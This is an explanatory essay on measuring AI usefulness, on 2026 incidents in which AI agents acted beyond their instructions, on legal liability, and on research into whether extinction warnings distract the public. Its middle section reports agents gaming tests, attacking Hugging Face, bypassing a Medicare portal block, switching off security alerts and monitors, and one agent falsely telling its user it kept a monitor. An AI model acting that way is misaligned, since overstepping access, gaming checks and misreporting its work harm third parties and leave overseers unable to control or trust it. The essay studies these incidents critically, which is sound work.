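An AI system may complete a task in a test and still leave work for somebody else. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. A company that counted passes would have overestimated the agents' usefulness by a factor of two, even before counting the time its staff spent finding the changes to reject.

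The gap looks much larger in figures from inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 on how often AI succeeds at their employees' real tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times higher for Google, at about six hours, and 33 times higher for OpenAI, at about nine hours.

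Part of the difference arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Employees also give AI vague or impossible requests, and Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure to account for them. He says the gap is widening. If he is right, that matters more than its size, because a measure that doubles every few months would close even a hundredfold gap, about seven doublings, within a few years. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard for some work, such as research, where a bad draft can be discarded, and a lax one for other work, such as payroll, where one payslip in five would be wrong.

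However, Kokotajlo told readers of the newsletter Second Thoughts in spring 2026 that the leading AI companies' revenue had overtaken the forecast in *AI 2027*. Earlier that year, he and a co-writer had graded the scenario and found events moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. They gave the worst grade to its forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

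The newsletter's writer put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion a year. He thinks this is enormous for such a young technology, but low for systems as capable as the benchmarks imply. Both judgements are reasonable. Customers do not pay that much for something useless, so the figure is evidence against the view that AI mostly fails at work. But it is well under 0.1% of world economic output, and revenue measures what customers pay, which could be far more or far less than what they gain.

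### Why counting users and counting hours give different pictures

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI. It also suggested that workers used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, it raises output per hour across the economy by 0.125% to 0.875%. Headlines about the 40% gave the impression that AI had already spread through the economy, but the small share of working hours suggests its role was still marginal.

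A workplace can have many AI users and still do little of its work with AI. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who work 40 hours a week, and 400 of them use a chatbot for half an hour a week each. Then 40% of the staff are users, but AI is involved in only 200 of the firm's 40,000 weekly hours, or 0.5%. If those 400 people later use it for ten hours a week each, the share of hours rises to 10%, but the number of users doesn't change. User counts therefore exaggerate AI's effect early on, when many people are trying it, and don't reflect much of the later growth.

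Counting hours also misses work that AI does unattended, and agents are making this problem worse. An employee might spend five minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night, but a survey of her hours would record only the five minutes. Neither measure shows what the time was worth, since an hour spent polishing emails counts the same as an hour spent finding a fault in a power station.

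Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded only that AI had probably more than doubled what each of them achieved. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it for less important purposes.

Employment changes more slowly than any of these. The joint statement predicts that people will move to other tasks as AI takes over their old ones. The continued growth in software jobs that Narayanan described to Mounk fits that prediction, but the same growth could occur if firms had not yet worked out how many programmers they could do without. Total job numbers can also hide a change in who is employed, if firms keep experienced staff and stop hiring beginners.

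### The predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has not yet failed. According to the projection that oliviahelens cited, AI will not match the best of them until mid-2027. The prediction is practical to test. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, so a forecast of 70% for an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Suppose AI and a human team answer the same questions, AI's average score is better by 0.01, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.1. About 400 independent questions would be enough to distinguish a real lead from luck with 95% confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say before the results came in whether a lead of 0.01 is "meaningful".

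The prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests is harder to test, because experimenters can't ethically use large stakes. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in a scenario he wrote in 2021, which slightly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. But propaganda reaches strangers who can ignore it, and a chatbot that somebody has confided in for months has a much better chance of influencing that person. Records of fraud and of harm to heavy users would test the prediction better than staged debates do.

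### Observations that would favour one side

Second Thoughts says that the two views make largely similar predictions about the period before strong AGI arrives. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, expects useful evidence before then, but worries that people will not change their minds unless it is conclusive.

Some of that evidence could come within a year or two. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate after the company has used up its backlog of human research, gw's explanation will look much weaker and self-improvement more likely. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's rate of progress doubled once and should now hold steady. If its models are increasingly building their successors, progress should instead speed up again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeat their experiment with stronger models, one accepted paper could be luck, but several on unrelated questions would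 remove much of the best current evidence that people are still needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if models' loss kept falling but the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google barely grew. It would also gain support if AI's share of working hours rose by only a percentage point or two a year despite much better models. A jump in that share within two years, across ordinary firms as well as technology companies, would be evidence against their forecast even if people still ran AI research.

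The companies hold most of the early evidence. In their joint statement, both groups warned that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and asked for information about capabilities to reach the public quickly. OpenAI has published its loss figures and monthly success rates on its staff's tasks, and Google has published a similar chart for a single period. Naam complains that Anthropic, whose work METR found to be accelerating, has released nothing as detailed.

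## Whether AI systems stay under human direction, and who answers for them

Karnofsky and Gwern argued about whether AI could stay a tool before anyone had built the systems they were describing. Companies now run thousands of agents, and in 2026 some companies disclosed cases in which agents did things no one had asked for. Those cases are the best evidence so far on whether people still direct such systems, and one of them has led to a lawsuit over who is to blame.

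### What would make a system more than a tool

A system starts to look like more than a tool if it acts for a long time without anyone steering it, chooses steps that nobody specified, or works against its instructions. Each of these alone is weak evidence. A weather satellite runs unattended for years, a route planner picks roads its user never named, and a faulty printer keeps printing after its owner cancels the job. But none of them tries another way to get the same result when something blocks the first, or keeps trying when the obstacle is a rule.

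Researchers can test for that pattern without deciding whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. They can change the obstacle an agent faces and see whether it tries another route to the same result. A chess program finds a new line of attack when one is blocked, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. An AI system that breaks into a hospital's computers is also just as dangerous if it feels nothing.

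Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it. This text may not accurately describe what produced the action, so "motive" here means only the reason an agent wrote down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation and break into a practice target in one prescribed way. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

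METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that, in OpenAI's first account, the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that most were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scoring program and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

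Those figures are rough, because METR used an AI model to sort the reasons and had no time to check the sorting carefully. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. But the general picture fits what the agents did. They had already worked out how to produce passing answers, but held back because they believed a second check would catch them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have cheated without attacking anybody.

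Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher asking for access to private data. Most carried on, and one explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can keep control of AI relies partly on monitoring. People could still cut the agents off, but Hugging Face did so rather than OpenAI, which had launched them.

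### The Medicare portal and the missing monitors

A smaller incident had already taken place in Australia on 18 June. An OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines during an internal test when a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the block. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

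Human oversight was slow at both OpenAI and the Australian government. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox. The government had not noticed the breach on its own.

In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened the systems meant to catch them misbehaving. One agent was told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, took this to cover automatic alerts to the security team, and switched them off. The other, while moving a program, removed the program's monitor so that its copy would match an example, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards,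 and that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe.

OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent's false denial is harder to excuse than its removal of the monitor. A programmer copying code in a hurry might drop the monitor by accident, but this agent had thought about the monitor before removing it. It might still have lost track of its changes, and a single transcript may not show whether it did.

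### How often models cheat

Disclosed incidents do not show how common such behaviour is, because companies can report only what they find. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, began publishing figures that allow comparison. It measures how often agents exploit a loophole to get credit for a task instead of doing the work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

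| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat from the rewards they get in training. If so, developers have considerable influence over how much their models cheat, and the models at the bottom of the table could have been better products.

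Even the lowest cheating rate is not negligible. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's warning that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent has 100 independent chances to cheat, a rate of 0.8% gives it a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and a rate of 4.1% gives it a 98% chance.

### Defective products or systems with goals

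Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, holds OpenAI responsible for the July attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blaming a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), he compares AI with a car or a toy and says that nobody may test a potentially harmful product without proper safeguards.

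METR's timeline supports him. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and wiped the messages, then approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, agents had found a new way to communicate.

Other people stress what the agents did with the opportunity. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thought it was the first time "something quite autonomous" had done this. Nobody told the agents to attack his company. They divided the work among themselves, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks,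 because the results would help the others. This differs from a faulty calculator giving wrong answers, because the agents recruited one another to find out how they would be checked.

The teamwork may have an ordinary explanation. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, so behavior that was useful there may have carried over to a setting where it did harm. METR did not investigate this because it was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI.

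These two readings conflict less than they seem to. Bonta's complaint treats the models as more than toys, since it accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the danger arises when safeguards are missing. A company can be careless with a system that pursues goals, and its carelessness is more serious if the system is resourceful. The remaining disagreement is about how far the problem extends. If it comes from badly designed tests and weak isolation, better engineering should mostly remove it. But training may have given the models a general tendency to get around people, which would reappear in other work.

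Experiments could help determine why the agents behaved this way. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. If OpenAI repeated the test with only solvable tasks and the cheating nearly disappeared, the setting would be mostly to blame. For the October cases, researchers could give agents work in which keeping the monitor has no disadvantage and no instruction could be mistaken for permission to remove it. An agent whose only fault is applying instructions too broadly should then leave the monitor alone. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

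According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute put a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a setting like those behind the summer's incidents, and the model wrote malicious code and tried to manipulate people to solve a task. The problem was therefore not limited to the research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the July attack. But because the institute deliberately recreated the setting, the result does not show what Astra would do in ordinary work. The low rate Gray Swan found for the later GPT-6.2 Astra is encouraging on that point, though Gray Swan's 25 scenarios may not put a model under the same pressure as an impossible task.

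Training records would be even more informative. METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training produced them, ideally with independent researchers. It would be reasonable to call the July behaviour a defect if engineers could trace it to a particular reward, remove that reward and see the behaviour vanish in unrelated tasks as well. If the behaviour kept returning in new forms, "defect" would be too mild a word.

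On present evidence, the agents pursued goals in every sense that matters to the people they affected, but those goals arose from their assignments. The July agents' goal was to pass a test, and the Medicare agent's was to answer a question. None of these incidents shows an agent with a lasting goal of its own, as people who fear a takeover expect, but they do show that an agent can do serious harm without one.

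### The defence that the AI did it

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *AB 316* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The University of San Diego (2025) wrote to the governor that the bill only clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

The act applies whether AI is a tool or something more. It defines AI as a machine-based system with varying autonomy that infers from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs that can affect the world. The definition does not mention a mind, and it would cover a sepsis alarm as well as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

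Employment law shows why the rule is useful. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even though employees have minds and make their own choices. But the employer can often avoid liability by showing that the employee was pursuing personal business at the time. A company whose AI agent strayed from its task might have tried a similar argument, which AB 316 appears to rule out.

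CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) explains that defendants can still dispute what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. An agent's developer and the firm that deployed it can also blame each other, leaving a court to divide the loss between them. Both may argue that no sensible company would have expected the agent to do what it did. That argument weakens with every incident that companies disclose, but it is stronger when the behaviour is strange, so the nature of AI can still affect the verdict.

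### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the case Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair-competition law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents into other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought under AB 316, which only removes a defence. California alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

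OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. This is a poor defence, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. If every carmaker's brakes failed, each would still have to answer for its own cars. A problem known to the whole industry is also easier to foresee.

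The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up profits from any misconduct, and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court might count differently, but the ordered changes could well matter more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on either claim. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, since much of it concerns attacks on power grids and hospitals that have not happened.

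Criminal law fits less well, because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to get into a system and knew they had no permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the Medicare breach. An Australian task force is examining whether the breach broke the law and whether the law suits AI that can act this way, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

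### Liability without fault in Europe

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further than AB 316 by not requiring a person injured by a defective product to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

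In most cases, manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates individuals, not companies. It covers only products supplied commercially, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the attack as an internal prototype not intended for release. Some of the most capable agents may therefore do damage before product law applies to them.

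### Why not make the agent answer for itself?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. A robot would not need a mind to have this status, since companies are already legal persons, which lets them own property, sign contracts and be sued.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

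His point about responsibility holds without a religious premise. An agent has no money unless somebody gives it some. If Australia could sue only the agent that entered the Medicare portal, it might win and collect nothing, and the company that ran the agent would have less reason to be careful. Supporters of personhood can answer that the law could require insurance for every agent and still hold its owner liable. But then the owner and the insurer would be paying, and it is hard to see what the agent's legal status would add. Consciousness may well be relevant to whether an AI system has rights, but that is a separate question. Someone who decided that an AI system deserved protection could still expect its developer to pay for the damage it did.

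All these rules depend on finding a defendant who can pay. OpenAI expects that open-source models will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July, and a victim may never discover who ran such a model. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds everything it owns, because it cannot lose more than that. People who see the July agents as defective products and people who see them as systems with goals can support the same lawsuit. They are more likely to disagree about whether a government should wait for harm before it acts.

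## Whether distant dangers and promises lower public concern about present problems

Elected governments are more likely to act on a harm if voters worry about it, so part of the distraction argument is about public concern. Researchers can test that part directly by showing people different stories about AI and then asking them all the same questions.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychological idea behind the argument comes from research on the environment. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, describes a "finite pool of worry", meaning that when people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, trace the hypothesis to a 1997 attempt to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

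Weber's main evidence is an experiment with farmers in Argentina, who made the same planting decisions in two scenarios, the second of which added a seasonal forecast of unfavourable weather. Each time they rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about the climate, national politics, the cost of supplies and the price of crops at harvest. After the forecast they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation was the same. But the drop could have come merely from answering the same question twice, because the experiment only compared answers before and after the forecast.

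Weber also points to the 2008 financial crisis. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009. The drop fits the hypothesis, but many things besides the economy changed in those 18 months.

In these examples the competing worries were largely unrelated. Fear of extinction and fear of losing a job to software are both about AI, so one might increase the other. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes this rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat spreads to others. The two hypotheses predict opposite results from the same experiment. Under affect generalisation, a person frightened by a story about AI escaping human control might also distrust the AI that screens job applications.

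Weber describes another habit that could distract people even if their capacity for worry is unlimited. People who take one step against a risk often take no more, apparently because the first step makes them feel less endangered. Farmers who could store grain, for instance, were less likely to irrigate or to buy crop insurance. A voter who hears that the government has passed a law against rogue AI might likewise feel that somebody has dealt with AI. The farming example is weak evidence for this, though, because a farmer with a full grain store needs insurance less.

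### Climate concern during the pandemic

COVID-19 was an unusually good test of the hypothesis because an enormous new worry arrived everywhere within weeks. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked people's worries in the United States, Italy and China, along with coverage in the news and on Twitter. As worry about the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. The result is more persuasive because Weber was one of the researchers.

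Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

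This does not quite refute the hypothesis, because the 14 months between the surveys also included mass climate protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern while the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the virus affected people's lives much more directly. They suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. If so, older, more familiar concerns may survive competition better than new ones, which for most people include the harms of AI.

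Attention to climate change fell much further than worry about it. In Britain, tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% of the total in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, too few to have halved the climate share by diluting it. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing about climate change fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

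Some researchers count this as support for the original hypothesis. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* that people tweeted less about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. The tweets also expressed less fear and anger, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But people can stop posting about a danger and still be worried about it, as the British respondents apparently were. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed and notes that worry about the climate has fallen during armed conflicts.

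The pandemic studies suggest that talk of extinction from AI is more likely to draw conversation away from discrimination and unemployment than to make people less worried about them. That could still matter, because politicians notice what people talk about.

### Five headlines about AI

The most direct test for AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

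Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that only their subject would differ between groups.

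Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance it would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table shows the difference in ratings, in points on the scale shown, between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing. A positive number means the headlines raised the rating.

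| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
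| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted the P values upwards, because one would expect three or four hypotheses to pass that test by chance even if none were true.

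The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, which confirms that participants absorbed them. The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. Concern rose in six of the seven estimates for those harms, though only one of the increases is statistically significant. That increase mildly supports the idea that fear of one AI risk spreads to others.

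The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, as the distraction argument predicts. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check their earlier results, and the fall did not reappear. The third experiment's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could well be chance. A large distraction effect on these ratings is therefore unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

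Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says this means people are much more worried about present risks. That goes a little beyond the ratings, because a person can worry more about a house fire than a leaking tap even if they think the fire is unlikely. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, which is surprising if they took extinction literally.

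### How far the result reaches

Participants spent a few minutes reading five headlines, but the critics are worried about years of such stories. A small effect might build up with repetition, or it might fade, as the effects of a single news story often do. By early 2024 many participants had probably already seen warnings of extinction, which had been in the news since the previous spring. If those warnings had already lowered concern about present harms, they would have done so in the control group too, and the experiment could not have detected it.

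The researchers also chose what participants in the experiments read. Readers have limited time, so reading about superintelligence leaves less time for reading about a welfare agency's faulty software. Someone who never hears of the faulty software cannot worry about it, however large their pool of worry. The pandemic studies suggest that topics do compete for attention in this way.

People can rate every harm 8 out of 10 without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to support a petition for responsible AI development, but they tested the distraction hypothesis mainly on the ratings. A choice that requires a trade-off, such as dividing a donation between two charities, would be a more demanding test of people's priorities.

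Finally, the participants were members of the public on a website that pays people to take part in research. A senator choosing which of two bills gets a hearing, or a foundation choosing which of two applicants gets a grant, could be just as concerned about discrimination as before and still choose the option that doesn't address it. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

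### Which warnings move people to act

People may agree that a risk is serious without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages about AI that would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilise the public. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about it would fail.

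In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the message in each set most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last with most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

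Each theme had only three messages, so wording can greatly affect the ranking. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The method also forces people to choose between messages, so it can show that messages about jobs beat messages about extinction, but not that either was persuasive. Because everybody saw a mixture of themes, the test cannot show whether reading about extinction made anyone care less about jobs.

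If warnings of extinction leave most people unmoved, they are unlikely to draw much energy away from campaigns about jobs, which makes one form of the distraction argument less plausible. Internet search data support this. When newspapers reported in August 2025 that a 16-year-old had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" far exceeded those for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" also rose.

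Trippenbach and colleagues hope to use concern about present harms to reduce distant dangers as well. Parents who are angry about chatbots might demand safety tests before release, independent audits and clear liability, all of which could also help to prevent a catastrophe. The group acknowledges that lawmakers might instead set only an age limit. Its earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Campaigners against present harms may therefore lose more attention to those subjects than to superintelligence.

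All of this predates the break-ins and resignations of summer and autumn 2026, which made the loss of control over AI much less abstract, so the same 18 messages might rank differently today.

### Polls since September 2026

In American polls, fear of extinction and the expectation of job losses from AI have both risen on the left and barely changed on the right. That is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if fear of extinction drew concern away from present harms. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58%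 in 2024 to 75% in June 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%.

Fear of extinction and worry about jobs both grew on the left, and neither grew on the right. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, because something else, such as distrust of technology executives or of the Trump administration, could have raised both. Worry about jobs might also have risen further without the talk of extinction. But anyone who thinks such talk greatly lowers concern about present problems has to explain why worry about jobs rose in the group whose fear of extinction grew most.

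Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has figures from before and after the summer's incidents and the September warnings. On 30 September it reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives was 53%, little changed since March. The warnings did not noticeably lower or raise concern about everyday harm. But the question is broad, and concern about a particular harm, such as biased hiring, could have changed without affecting the total.

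Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm.

An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that autumn asked about near and distant risks in one list, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. These are the shares of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each:

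| Possible result of AI's growth | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Here too, people who worry more about extinction tend to worry more about a nearer danger. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of both extinction (40% against 24%) and greater inequality (66% against 36%).

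The figures of 73% in one poll and 33% in the other differ mostly because of wording. Being "somewhat concerned" that something could happen is a much weaker opinion than calling it a high risk. A critic who wants to show that extinction dominates public concern will prefer the 73% figure.

AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes a poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, as they would if Congress had time for only one.

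### Why promises need a separate test

A promise that AI will soon repair a present harm might make people see less point in paying to stop it, even if they still believe the harm is serious.

Suppose a town is considering a $120 million plant to recycle the water that a data centre uses. The plant would save the town $10 million a year for 20 years, or $200 million in all. Now the residents hear that AI may make the plant unnecessary after five years. If they think the chance of this is 60%, they should expect the plant to save $50 million in the first five years and only $60 million in the other fifteen. That total of $110 million is less than the plant costs, so it is no longer worth building. The residents are still as concerned about water as before, so their ratings of the harm in a survey would not show the change.

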